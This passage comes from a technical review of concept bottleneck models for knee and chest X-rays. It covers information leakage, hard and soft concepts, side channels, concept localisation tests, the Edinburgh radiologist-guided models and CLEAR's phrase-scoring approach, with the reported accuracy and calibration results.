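For knees, the list of ten findings leaves out little that is needed to predict the grade. The independent model gives the cleanest comparison because it uses the same f with true and predicted findings. Its error in the grade was 0.16 with all ten true values and 0.44 with predicted ones, or about 0.03 and 0.19 when squared. Most of the model's error therefore arises when g misreads the X-ray, and a longer list of findings or a more complex f could remove only a little of it.

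The 0.16 probably makes the model look better than it is, since some of the stored zeros reflect people's grades. Some of the apparent misreadings are disagreements with one radiologist, who may be wrong.

The one-finding test is also limited evidence about Koh's ten-finding model, because that model's list of findings is nearly complete. Leakage helps joint training less when the named findings already contain most of the information needed to predict the grade. It can still help, because extra information can make up for findings that g predicts wrongly. The joint model's slightly lower error (0.42, against 0.44 for the independent model) could come from this leakage or from f adapting to g's usual mistakes.

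### Yes-or-no concepts

One remedy is to give f only a "yes" or "no" for each concept (hard concepts) instead of a probability (soft concepts). Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the two on Koh's bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. For the patients, the models used concepts such as "severe fever" to predict an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. In the hard models, f learned from true yes-or-no values, so it could not learn to use extra information encoded in the probabilities.

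Hard models usually predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent that some concepts exclude each other. If an animal has either fur or scales and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, separate predictions imply a 25 percent chance of both. A soft model's f can learn to interpret the two scores, but a hard model's f may receive the impossible combination. Havasi and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive hard model, which predicts the concepts one after another and takes the earlier predictions into account.

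These are the percentages they report, where "all concepts" means that the model got every concept right for the same bird or patient:

| Model | Birds: all concepts | Birds: species | Patients: all concepts | Patients: warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 | 38.7 | 45.9 |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1 | 82.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 | 38.7 | 46.6 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4 | 81.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 |

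The joint model named 82.1 percent of the birds correctly but almost never got all 112 concepts right. This need not contradict Koh and colleagues, who found the concepts accurate at the same λ, because getting every concept right is a much stricter test. If a model got each concept right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all 112 right for only about 3 percent of the birds. The effect of correcting the concepts is more informative. When Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the joint models' accuracy fell quickly, while the hard models' accuracy rose.

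Models with plain hard concepts were less accurate than the joint model, by 2.6 percentage points on the bird data and 1.3 on the patient data. The bird comparison favors the hard models, because they had a two-layer f and the soft models had a linear one. The autoregressive version recovers most or all of the loss, but by Havasi and colleagues' approximate timings, it took about five times as long to train as a soft model on the bird data and seven times as long on the patient data.

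Hard concepts do not guarantee a meaningful explanation either. Mahinpei and colleagues invented concepts by splitting the space of digit pictures in two at random, so "yes" meant only that a picture fell on one side of the split. With 100 such concepts, the true yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was even with 78.3 percent accuracy, and the soft predictions reached 92.4 percent. The first figure shows that a long enough list of concepts can predict a label well even if nobody could say what any of them means. It isn't leakage in the strict sense, since the information is in the true values.

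### Giving the extra information its own channel

Hard models lose more accuracy when the concepts leave out something that matters. To address this, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no features that the model learns. When they trained models on only some of the concepts, a hard model with a side channel predicted about as well as a leaky joint model. The side channel carried the extra information separately, whereas the joint model had mixed it into the scores for its named concepts.

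Users can also switch off the side channel. A small extra network then estimates its values from the named concepts alone, so the model predicts without any further information from the image. Comparing the predictions made with and without the side channel gives a completeness score, the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts contain. A score of 1 means that nothing is missing, and a low score means that the designers' list of concepts is too short.

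The drawback is that part of the prediction now rests on features nobody can name. Researchers disagree about whether a side channel also makes corrections less effective. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites Havasi and colleagues for the view that it does, but in that team's own experiments, corrections for the patients worked as well as in a model trained on every concept. For the birds, they fell behind only when the model had one or two groups of concepts.

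An extra channel keeps other information out of the named concept scores only if the design includes another safeguard against leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also added an unnamed channel to their model that lacked the third concept, but they kept soft scores and joint training. The new channel did not reliably capture the missing concept, and the two named scores still carried some information about it.

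### A defence of some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) counts side channels as a form of leakage and argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without any leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the named concepts miss and if each concept's contribution to the label sits in the part of the model that a correction overwrites.

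To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and gave a model 500 unnamed numbers alongside them. With ordinary joint training, the model hardly responded to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga then added a loss term that measures the error in the predicted species when every named concept is replaced with its true value. f has to use the corrected values to keep that error low. The new model responded well to corrections and identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independent model without leakage. Their concept scores were about equally accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

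Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights each model used for each species. On average, the leaky model and the independent one shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a leaky model without the extra term shared 2.01 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independent one. It is weaker evidence that the concepts explain its predictions, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. A list of the top five concepts would not show where the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy come from.

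*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that models representing each concept by a list of numbers, instead of one, may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks because they tend to leak more. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that several such models respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage. Both claims can be true, since a model can respond properly when someone corrects a wing colour and still base much of its answer on something else.

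For medical images, it matters a lot what the leaked information is. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it may include shortcuts but sets the problem aside as one that all neural networks share. A radiologist cannot set it aside so easily, because unnamed numbers could hold a hospital's marker as well as a real sign of disease. The case for tolerating leakage is also weaker for knees than for bird images labelled with 22 concepts, since the ten knee findings already come close to determining the grade.

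### Concepts read from the wrong place

A score may be accurate and free of leakage but still come from the wrong part of the image. If bone spurs usually accompany a narrowed joint space, g can predict spurs fairly well from the narrowing. The printed explanation would then include spurs even though the model had computed that score without detecting them.

Margeloiu and colleagues examined this with heat maps for the bird concepts. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg with all three methods tried (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). Joint and independent models both had the problem, so hiding the species from g during training does not fix it.

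Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing heat-map methods may be unsuited to concept models. Their doubt is reasonable, because several of these methods did poorly in the randomisation tests. If a map doesn't highlight the leg, the model may be ignoring the leg, or the map may be wrong.

Changing the image avoids that ambiguity. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, leave the part of the image that shows a concept untouched, alter the rest and record how far the concept's score moves. In a picture of an apple beside a bowl, covering the bowl should not affect the score for "apple". If it falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the score depended on the bowl. They use three versions of the test:

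- An algorithm searches for the change outside the concept's region that moves the score most.
- The researchers cover the region of an unrelated concept with a constant value.
- They compare real images in which the concept has the same true value and take the largest difference in its score.

Many of the tested concept models failed, some even on data that contained no shortcut to learn. The tests also have weaknesses. The search can produce images that no camera would take, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison of real images can't distinguish a badly located concept from an ordinary error, because a single misread image is enough to produce a large difference. Covering an unrelated region is the easiest test to interpret, but someone must mark where each concept is.

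### Findings that always occur together

The training data may be part of the cause. In Koh's version of the bird data, all birds of a species have the same concept labels, even if a wing is out of sight or a young bird looks different. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* that such labels prevent a model from learning which part of the picture belongs to which concept.

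They tested this with pictures of three playing cards on varied backgrounds, where the concepts were the cards themselves. In one dataset, they drew the cards at random from all 52. In another, the cards formed hands from a three-card version of poker, so some combinations were more common than others. In a third, they used only 11 cards and always made each type of hand from the same three cards. For example, every "pair" was the five of diamonds, the five of clubs and the ten of hearts.

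The models recognised the cards almost perfectly in all three datasets, with average accuracies above 99.9 percent, but the heat maps differed greatly between datasets. With random cards, most of the positive evidence for a card lay on that card, and with poker hands, somewhat less of it did. With fixed hands, only three of the 11 concepts had maps that consistently highlighted the right card. One of these, the five of clubs, was a false success, because the maps for the other cards also highlighted it whenever it was in the picture.

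A model can learn to report all three cards of a fixed hand after finding just one, without making mistakes on pictures like those it trained on. The model for fixed hands had the highest accuracy of the three models, at 99.99 percent. Accuracy on similar pictures therefore cannot reveal this fault, but a test could reveal it by showing the model the ten of hearts without the cards that usually appear with it.

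Furby and colleagues then tested models on chest X-rays from CheXpert, using 13 labels as concepts and "no finding" as the label to predict. They trained one set of models on each X-ray's own labels and the others on the most common fixed combinations of three, four or five findings. In an example from a model trained on three findings, the scores for lung opacity, fluid around the lung and support devices were 0.935, 0.936 and 0.937, and the three heat maps highlighted much the same areas. The models trained on individual labels produced distinct maps, and for most findings more of the positive evidence lay inside radiologists' outlines.

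Even so, the best share inside the outlines was only a little over 20 percent. In one X-ray, the map for consolidation highlighted the wrong lung. Furby and colleagues regard this as a reasonable error because the highlighted area was at least in the right organ, which is generous, since a doctor would want to know which lung. The method, Guided Grad-CAM, also builds on guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights. The maps, good or bad, therefore don't establish which parts of the image the model used.

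Another flaw in the comparison is that the fixed combinations attach false labels to X-rays that don't match them. Average concept accuracy was 76.8 percent with individual labels and between 57 and 61 percent with fixed ones. The poor maps could come from these false labels as much as from findings that always occur together. The playing cards are better evidence on this point, because every card listed in the labels was visible in the picture.

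Findings in real knees fall between the random cards and the fixed hands. Some knees have spurs without narrowing, or the reverse, and a model can learn from these which pixels belong to which finding. Furby and colleagues suggest training g and f separately when the task itself makes concepts occur together, because the two parts can then learn from different data. For knees, g could learn from a set with extra X-rays of large spurs beside a normal joint space, while f learns the grades from the usual mix of patients.

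## Chest X-ray concepts defined by a radiologist and taken from reports

The knee models learned from findings that radiologists had scored one by one. MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, has the reports radiologists wrote at the time instead of such scores. A group at the University of Edinburgh built three concept bottleneck models by searching those reports for phrases chosen by a radiologist. ClinicXAI (2024) detects lung cancer, and XpertXAI (2025) covers several diseases. XpertCausal (2026) models how each disease would appear on an X-ray and uses this to infer which disease is present.

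### From phrases to concept labels

For the first model, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024), in *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, asked a consultant radiologist to read 100 reports and highlight the phrases that would matter for a diagnosis. Without duplicates and irrelevant phrases, 28 remained. Of these, 24 pointed to cancer, such as "hilar mass" (the hilum is where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung), and four to a healthy scan, such as "lungs clear". A program then converted each report into 28 yes-or-no values:

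1. Keep only the sections headed Findings and Impression. Other sections give the patient's history or the reason for the X-ray, and "evaluate for pneumonia" is not evidence of pneumonia.
2. Remove punctuation and unneeded words, leaving a list of sentences.
3. Search the sentences for each phrase.
4. Ignore a match if the report negates it, as in "no mass".

The last step is the hardest, because a program has to determine which findings a "no" applies to. *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023) describes a program that looks for negations within a fixed number of words of each mention. Consider "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax" and "No pleural effusion but a large mass". In both sentences, the last word comes six words after "no". A program that looks back six words wrongly negates the mass, and one that looks back five wrongly reports a pneumothorax.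 The rules in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) handle both sentences correctly because they extend a negation across the clause and end it at contrast words such as "but".

Even rules based on grammar make mistakes. Irvin and colleagues explain that the CheXpert software analyses the structure of each sentence but counts a mention as positive if no rule for negation or uncertainty matches. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report with the conclusion "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which the software labelled as positive for pneumonia. This is probably because "no" grammatically modifies "consolidation", and no rule applied it to "pneumonia" as well.

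Hedged statements are also a problem because the Edinburgh models store each concept as yes or no, so a "possible mass" has to be recorded as one or the other. *Hesitation is defeat* (2025) points out that rules also miss doubts that a radiologist expresses without a marker such as "possibly".

To measure how much such errors matter, Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check the CheXpert software's labels for 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from the Stanford collection. On the MIMIC-CXR images, the radiologists agreed with 52 and 59 percent of the labels overall, but with only 15 and 30 percent of those for lung cancer. At least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 of the Stanford images, and for 64 of these the original report supported the radiologist, so most of the errors arose when software converted the reports into labels. The sample had equal numbers of images for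 each of six labels, so the percentages do not apply to the collections as a whole.

XpertXAI and XpertCausal avoid these labels by using phrase lists to extract both diagnoses and concepts from the reports. This may be an improvement, but the audit tested only the CheXpert software, so it did not measure how many errors the phrase lists produce.

### ClinicXAI's 28 phrases and six groups

The researchers trained ClinicXAI on 2,374 X-rays, half with the CheXpert label for a lung lesion and half with the label "no finding". InceptionV3, a convolutional network, scored the concepts, and a second model predicted cancer from the scores. A decision tree worked best as the second model.

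The concept scores were poor with 28 separate phrases. The highest-scoring phrase captured 27.3 percent of the phrases present in the reports, and the top ten captured 88.1 percent. Many phrases were rare or nearly identical, such as "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities". The radiologist therefore sorted the phrases into six groups: mass, nodule, unremarkable, and irregularities of the hilum, the lung tissue and the mediastinum (the area between the lungs). The top-scoring group then captured 97.1 percent of the groups present.

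Cancer detection also improved. The F1 score rose from 0.757 with 28 phrases to 0.942 with six groups. An InceptionV3 network that predicted cancer directly scored 0.780. F1 combines the share of cancer predictions that are correct with the share of cancers that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

The six groups are less informative than these results suggest. The "mass" group includes the phrases "lung cancer", "carcinoma", "neoplasm" and "tumor", so the concept label can be positive because the report names the diagnosis. Explaining a cancer prediction by the presence of a "mass" is then partly circular. "Unremarkable" is also nearly another name for the healthy class, which made up half the data. The researchers report the 97.1 percent figure for all 2,374 pairs, which would include the 1,923 used for training, so accuracy on new X-rays could be lower.

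In March 2025 the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *Leveraging Expert Input for Robust and Explainable AI-Assisted Lung Cancer Detection*. The new version introduced the name ClinicXAI and added a test with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a model fail. ClinicXAI withstood them much better than the plain network did.

### Comparing concepts with other explanations

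The Edinburgh group compared its concept explanations with several existing methods, including LIME and SHAP. LIME covers random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score. SHAP estimates how much each region contributes, on average, across many combinations of covered and uncovered regions. In the examples from the ClinicXAI study, the two methods gave different explanations, and both missed a large mass in the upper right lung while highlighting areas outside the lungs.

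The study also tested CXR-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays and writes reports on them. It correctly answered no when asked whether a healthy scan showed any features of lung cancer, but when asked which features of a healthy scan indicated lung cancer, it described a mass that did not exist. The researchers then ran their phrase search on CXR-LLaVA's reports, which contained 72.6 percent of the concepts in the radiologists' reports overall and 48.3 percent in the cancer cases. ClinicXAI's 97.1 percent is much higher, but it had been trained to predict exactly these six groups, whereas CXR-LLaVA had to mention them unprompted.

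Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, extended the comparison to XpertXAI, Grad-CAM and XCBs, which are bottleneck models that learn their own concepts instead of using an expert's list. One radiologist scored 60 X-rays. The existing methods often missed important diagnostic features and differed from the radiologist's assessment, while XpertXAI's concepts matched the radiologist's reasoning more closely. XpertXAI covers several diseases, but the radiologist assessed it only for lung cancer.

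A radiologist found the concepts more plausible, as one would expect since a radiologist helped write the list, but this doesn't show that the concepts are more faithful. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explained the plain InceptionV3 network, not XpertXAI, and a map that looks wrong to a radiologist may still describe that network correctly.

XpertXAI's explanations also have a weakness, because the model reports the two concepts with the highest predicted probabilities, whether or not its decision tree used them. For a patient with an obviously enlarged heart, scored at 0.95, and a subtle pneumothorax, the explanation would list the enlarged heart first even if the model had predicted only the pneumothorax.

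### From disease to finding and back

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) presents XpertCausal, a model meant to tie the explanation more closely to the diagnosis. Most bottleneck models go straight from findings to a diagnosis, but in the body the disease produces the findings. XpertCausal therefore models how likely each disease is to produce each finding, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the diseases from the findings.

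In 1990, a diagnostic system called QMR-DT used this type of model, but it could not process images. XpertCausal uses an InceptionV3 network to detect findings in the images.

The dataset has 40,083 pairs of an X-ray and a report from MIMIC-CXR, with 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing. There are 11 concepts and six labels. A radiologist rated each of the 66 possible links between a concept and a label as strong, weak or absent, which gave ten strong links and 11 weak ones:

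| Label | Strong links | Weak links |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious malignancy | Mass, nodular disease, irregular hilum or mediastinum | Opacities, pleural disease |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonitis, consolidation, infection | Nodular disease, opacities, pleural disease |
| Pleural effusion | Pleural disease | Mass, absent lung markings |
| Cardiac failure | Enlarged heart | Irregular hilum or mediastinum, opacities, pleural disease |
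| Pneumothorax | Absent lung markings | Pleural disease |
| No relevant finding | Unremarkable | None |

The pleura is the membrane around the lungs, and a pleural effusion is fluid between its two layers. Lung markings are mainly the shadows of blood vessels, and these shadows disappear where air has pushed the lung away from the chest wall.

XpertCausal combines the links with a formula called noisy-OR:

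P(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − η₁) × (1 − η₂) × …

Here η (eta) is the strength of the link from one disease to the finding, and the product includes one factor for each disease that is present. The leak, λ (lambda), is the chance that the finding appears without any of the listed diseases. Each disease present can produce the finding independently, and the finding is absent only if neither the diseases nor the leak produce it.

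For example, suppose a finding has a leak of 0.05 and one possible cause, a disease with a link strength of 0.7. The chance of the finding is 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.715 if the disease is present and 0.05 if it is absent. If 10 percent of patients have the disease, then among 1,000 patients, on average 71.5 of the 100 with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it show the finding. The probability of the disease is therefore 71.5/116.5, or about 0.61, when the finding is present, and about 0.03 when it is absent.

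In a model with two diseases, a finding that one disease already accounts for is weaker evidence for the other. Suppose a second disease, unrelated to the first, has a link strength of 0.4 to the same finding, and the doctor knows that the patient has it. The chance of the finding is then 0.43 without the first disease and 0.829 with it. The finding therefore raises the probability of the first disease from 0.10 to only about 0.18, instead of to 0.61.

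XpertCausal does this calculation for every combination of the six labels (at most 64), using each combination's frequency in the training data as its starting probability. Training adjusts the link strengths, which start from the radiologist's ratings, but any link the radiologist left out stays at zero.

The explanation lists the concepts that contributed most to the predicted diseases. The model measures each contribution by comparing how likely a finding is with and without the disease. In the example above, the ratio is 0.715/0.05, or 14.3, and its logarithm is 2.66. A finding with a weak link of 0.1 would count for less, with a ratio of 2.9 and a logarithm of 1.06.

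For an X-ray whose report mentioned a "hilar mass", the two correct concepts were a mass and an irregular hilum or mediastinum. XpertCausal returned both, while XpertXAI returned a mass and opacities.

### Accuracy, calibration and explanations

Rafferty and colleagues compared XpertCausal with XpertXAI, a plain InceptionV3 network, and a version of XpertCausal that learned all 66 links from the data:

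| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Plain InceptionV3 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The calibration error measures how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. To calculate it, researchers group predictions with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with the proportion of its patients who have the disease. If a model gives 100 X-rays a probability of 0.80 and 75 of the patients have the disease, the gap for that group is 0.05. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

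All three concept models use the same network to score the concepts, so the differences between them come from the second stage. But replacing XpertXAI with the learned-links model both reverses the direction of the model and replaces a decision tree with a smooth formula. A tree gives the same score to every X-ray that ends up on the same branch, and these ties can lower the AUROC. The F1 score, which depends only on the final yes-or-no predictions, barely changed (0.680 against 0.685). Some of the gain in AUROC may therefore come from dropping the tree, and a comparison with a simple weighted sum of the same concepts would have helped settle this.

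The advantage of the radiologist's links over the learned ones is also hard to interpret. The learned-links model could have reached the radiologist's structure by setting 45 links to zero, and overfitting seems unlikely with only 66 links and about 32,000 training pairs. One model started from the radiologist's ratings and the other from uniform strengths, so a better start may explain part of the difference.

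Rafferty and colleagues judged the explanations by counting how many of the concepts in each report appeared among a model's top one to five. XpertCausal captured the largest share when the list was short, as it normally would be for a doctor. The models' results became more similar as the list grew, and at five concepts the learned-links model was slightly ahead. This test measures agreement with the report. No radiologist has yet formally evaluated XpertCausal's explanations, and the researchers call such an evaluation an important next step.

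They also checked the final link strengths against the radiologist's table. These are the averages:

| Model | Strong links | Weak links | Absent links |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.727 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Learned links | 0.578 | 0.308 | 0.092 |

XpertCausal's links agree with the radiologist's table partly because they started from it and could not appear where it had none. The learned-links model gives better evidence for the table, because it started without the ratings and still gave the strong links the highest average and the absent links the lowest.

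The model also learned some links that make no medical sense, including one of 0.463 from pneumothorax to "unremarkable". Rafferty and colleagues cite this as a reason to constrain it with expert knowledge. But the link may accurately reflect the concept labels. Radiologists often call one part of an abnormal X-ray unremarkable. In one report that Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the right lung is almost completely opaque and the outline of the heart is "unremarkable". A phrase search could mark that whole X-ray as unremarkable. If this is common, using the radiologist's table removes the link without correcting the labels.

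### A weak baseline and shared report text

The plain network's AUROC of 0.683 makes the concept models look better than they probably are. In their study of public datasets, Rafferty and Rajan trained seven standard networks on 35,892 MIMIC-CXR images with six similar labels. The AUROCs ranged from 0.760 to 0.893, and six of the seven networks scored higher than XpertCausal's 0.797. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't exact, because the labels came from the CheXpert software and one was an enlarged heart instead of cardiac failure.

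The concept scores also suggest that the plain network underperformed. The same InceptionV3 design reached an average AUROC of 0.801 on the 11 concepts, including 0.907 for "unremarkable", 0.865 for an enlarged heart and 0.842 for pleural disease. Each of these three concepts is close in meaning to one of the six labels, so a network that can detect them should predict the labels with an AUROC well above 0.683. The results are therefore poor evidence that adding concepts makes a classifier more accurate, though they do support the claim that XpertCausal improves on XpertXAI.

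Another problem is that the concepts and the diagnoses come from the same report. "Infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung) are used as concepts for pneumonia, but both are closer to diagnoses than to visible findings. A radiologist who writes "consistent with infection" has already made the inference that the model is supposed to explain. If a program misreads a negated sentence that mentions both consolidation and pneumonia, it gets both labels wrong in the same way, and a model that reproduces the mistake is scored as correct on both. The test would be stronger if radiologists who had not seen the reports labeled the findings on the images.

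The concept definitions and the table of links also came from a single radiologist. Rafferty and colleagues reply that the concepts are standard findings and that one radiologist usually reads an X-ray alone. This defence is reasonable for the concepts but weaker for the links. The table links consolidation only to pneumonia, whereas the Fleischner Society's glossary doesn't tie it to a particular cause, and tumour is one possibility. XpertCausal therefore can't use consolidation as evidence of cancer, however often the two occur together. Another radiologist might have added that link. In the label audit, the two radiologists disagreed on 24 of the 120 MIMIC-CXR images.

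Rafferty and colleagues have not yet tested XpertCausal on X-rays from another hospital. The seven standard networks, trained on MIMIC-CXR, performed close to chance on the Stanford images, with AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.582. XpertCausal's table of links would stay the same at a new hospital, but its concept scores come from a network that could fail in the same way.

### A finding that is not on the list

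Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report of a broken rib with a displaced fragment and a small effusion beside it, possibly of blood. Under their six labels, the X-ray counts only as an effusion. If the rib had broken without an effusion, the correct label would be "no relevant finding", because the dataset defines that label as the absence of the other five. XpertCausal would also miss the fracture, because none of its 11 concepts is a fracture. Its best possible answer is a pleural effusion explained by pleural disease, which is true but omits the injury that probably caused the effusion.

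The network may well respond to the fracture internally, but the second stage receives only 11 numbers, none of which represents a fracture. At most, the fracture could change the score of a listed concept, such as pleural disease, and the explanation would then give the wrong reason. The leak covers only listed findings with unlisted causes, such as opacities from a collapsed lung, so it can't represent an unlisted finding. A doctor who notices the fracture can't enter it as a correction either.

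To add fractures as a concept, the researchers would need enough examples of them, and would have to write new phrases, search all the reports again, retrain the concept network and ask the radiologist to rate six more links. XpertCausal already scores some of its rarer concepts less well, with AUROCs of 0.725 for consolidation and 0.730 for an irregular hilum or mediastinum. ClinicXAI's concept scores became accurate only after the radiologist merged 28 phrases into six groups, and after that the model could no longer distinguish a cavity in the lung from a solid mass.

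## Scoring thousands of report phrases against an image

Adding a finding, such as a fracture, to a list of concepts takes much less work with an image-text model. The model learns from X-rays paired with their reports and can then score any phrase, such as "displaced rib fracture", against any image. In *CLEAR*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this to build a model that scores each chest X-ray against 368,294 phrases from radiology reports.

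### Matching X-rays to reports

An image-text model consists of two networks, called encoders. CLEAR's image encoder turns an X-ray of 448 by 448 pixels into a list of 768 numbers, and its text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two lists measures how well the text and the image match.

At first these similarities mean nothing. Contrastive training gives them meaning by taking a batch of X-rays with their reports and adjusting both encoders so that each X-ray is more similar to its own report than to the others in the batch. For one X-ray, the loss is

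loss = −log( e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ) + …) )

Here s₁ is the similarity to the X-ray's own report, s₂ and the rest are the similarities to other patients' reports, and τ (tau) sets how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an X-ray has a similarity of 0.5 to its own report and 0.3 and 0.1 to two others. The three terms are about 148, 20 and 3, so its own report gets 87 percent of the total and the loss is 0.14. If the first two similarities were swapped, its own report would get 12 percent and the loss would be 2.14. Training also applies the loss in reverse, from each report to the X-rays.

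According to Han and colleagues' model card, CLEAR learned from 873,342 pairs of radiographs and reports from 239,091 patients. The pairs came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert with its reports added, and a newer US collection, ReXGradient. Nobody labelled findings for this stage of training.

To look for a finding, a user writes two phrases, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", and compares how similar each is to the X-ray. This is called zero-shot recognition because the model was trained without labelled examples of the finding. If the similarities are a and b, the output is e^a / (e^a + e^b). With a = 0.30 and b = 0.20, it is 0.525.

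That number is not the chance that the patient has an effusion. Han and colleagues report that such outputs typically lie between 0.45 and 0.53, and CLEAR's calibration error in this setting ranged from 0.299 to 0.487 across four test sets. The scores can still rank patients well, and AUROC measures only that ranking.

### Bottlenecks without concept labels

The idea of replacing concept labels with text is older than CLEAR. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) converted trained networks into bottleneck models without changing the networks themselves. They measured how far a network's activations pointed along each concept vector in a set, then trained a linear model on these measurements. The vectors came either from 50 pairs of example images per concept or from the text encoder of CLIP, an image-text model for everyday pictures.

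For the skin lesion concepts, they used example images instead of CLIP's text, which they warned was less reliable on specialised terms such as "blue whitish veils". With eight concepts, the AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On a second skin collection it was 0.736 against 0.821, a gap too large to support their description of the two models as matching.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) automates the choice of concepts as well. A language model generates the concepts, an image-text model scores every training image against each one, and a new layer learns to reproduce those scores from the network's activations. A sparse final layer, in which most weights are zero, then predicts the label.

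*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a similar procedure for chest X-rays with and without pneumothorax. GPT-4o generated the concepts. Filters removed any that were longer than 50 characters, nearly identical to a label or to another concept, or unlike every training image. An image-text model for chest X-rays then scored the images, and an algorithm split each concept's scores into two groups, "yes" and "no". This kind of algorithm finds two groups even if the concept is absent from every image, so a "yes" may mean only a slightly higher score.

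### From phrases to a prediction

CLEAR takes its concepts from reports instead of a language model's general knowledge. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Ministral-8B, splits the conclusions of MIMIC-CXR reports into short observations, such as "tiny left pleural effusion". Without duplicates, 368,294 remain.
2. The trained encoders compute the similarity between the X-ray and each observation. These similarities are the concept scores.
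3. Another language model, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, represents the meaning of each observation as 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. CLEAR multiplies each embedding by the observation's concept score and adds up the results, which gives 4,096 totals for the X-ray.
4. For each label, a linear layer multiplies the totals by learned weights and adds them up.

The last step uses the embeddings, so phrases with similar embeddings automatically get similar weights. A linear layer directly on the concept scores would instead need 368,294 weights per label, and it would have to learn separately that "heart chronically enlarged" and "cardiac silhouette is mildly enlarged" mean much the same.

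Because steps 3 and 4 only multiply and add, anyone can work backwards from the prediction to each phrase. Suppose there are three phrases with embeddings of two numbers each, and the label is "enlarged cardiomediastinum", a widened outline of the heart and the area between the lungs. The linear layer has learned weights of 1 and 2. A phrase's own weight is therefore its first number plus twice its second:

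| Phrase | Concept score | Embedding | Phrase weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened mediastinum | 0.2 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged thoracic aorta | 0.1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Left lower lobe atelectasis | 0.4 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 0.76 |

The contributions add up to 1.10. The forward calculation gives the same result, because the two totals are 0.30 and 0.40, and 0.30 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.10. A radiologist who saw this table would notice that atelectasis supplies more than two thirds of the score, even though atelectasis is the collapse of part of the lung, not an enlarged mediastinum.

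CLEAR can also predict without a trained linear layer. To predict atelectasis, for example, it compares the 4,096 totals with the embeddings of "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis" and turns the two similarities into an output as before.

### Results on four test sets

Han and colleagues tested zero-shot predictions on collections from Vietnam (VinDr-CXR, 3,000 images), Spain (PadChest, 7,943) and Indiana (7,466). The main comparison was with CheXzero, a contrastive model that Tiu and colleagues published in the same journal in 2022. It learned from X-rays and reports without hand-made labels, but its predictions cannot be broken down into phrases. Averaging the AUROCs that Han and colleagues list for each finding gives:

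| Test set | Findings | CLEAR | CheXzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 21 | 0.782 | 0.750 |
| PadChest | 55 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Indiana | 30 | 0.708 | 0.673 |

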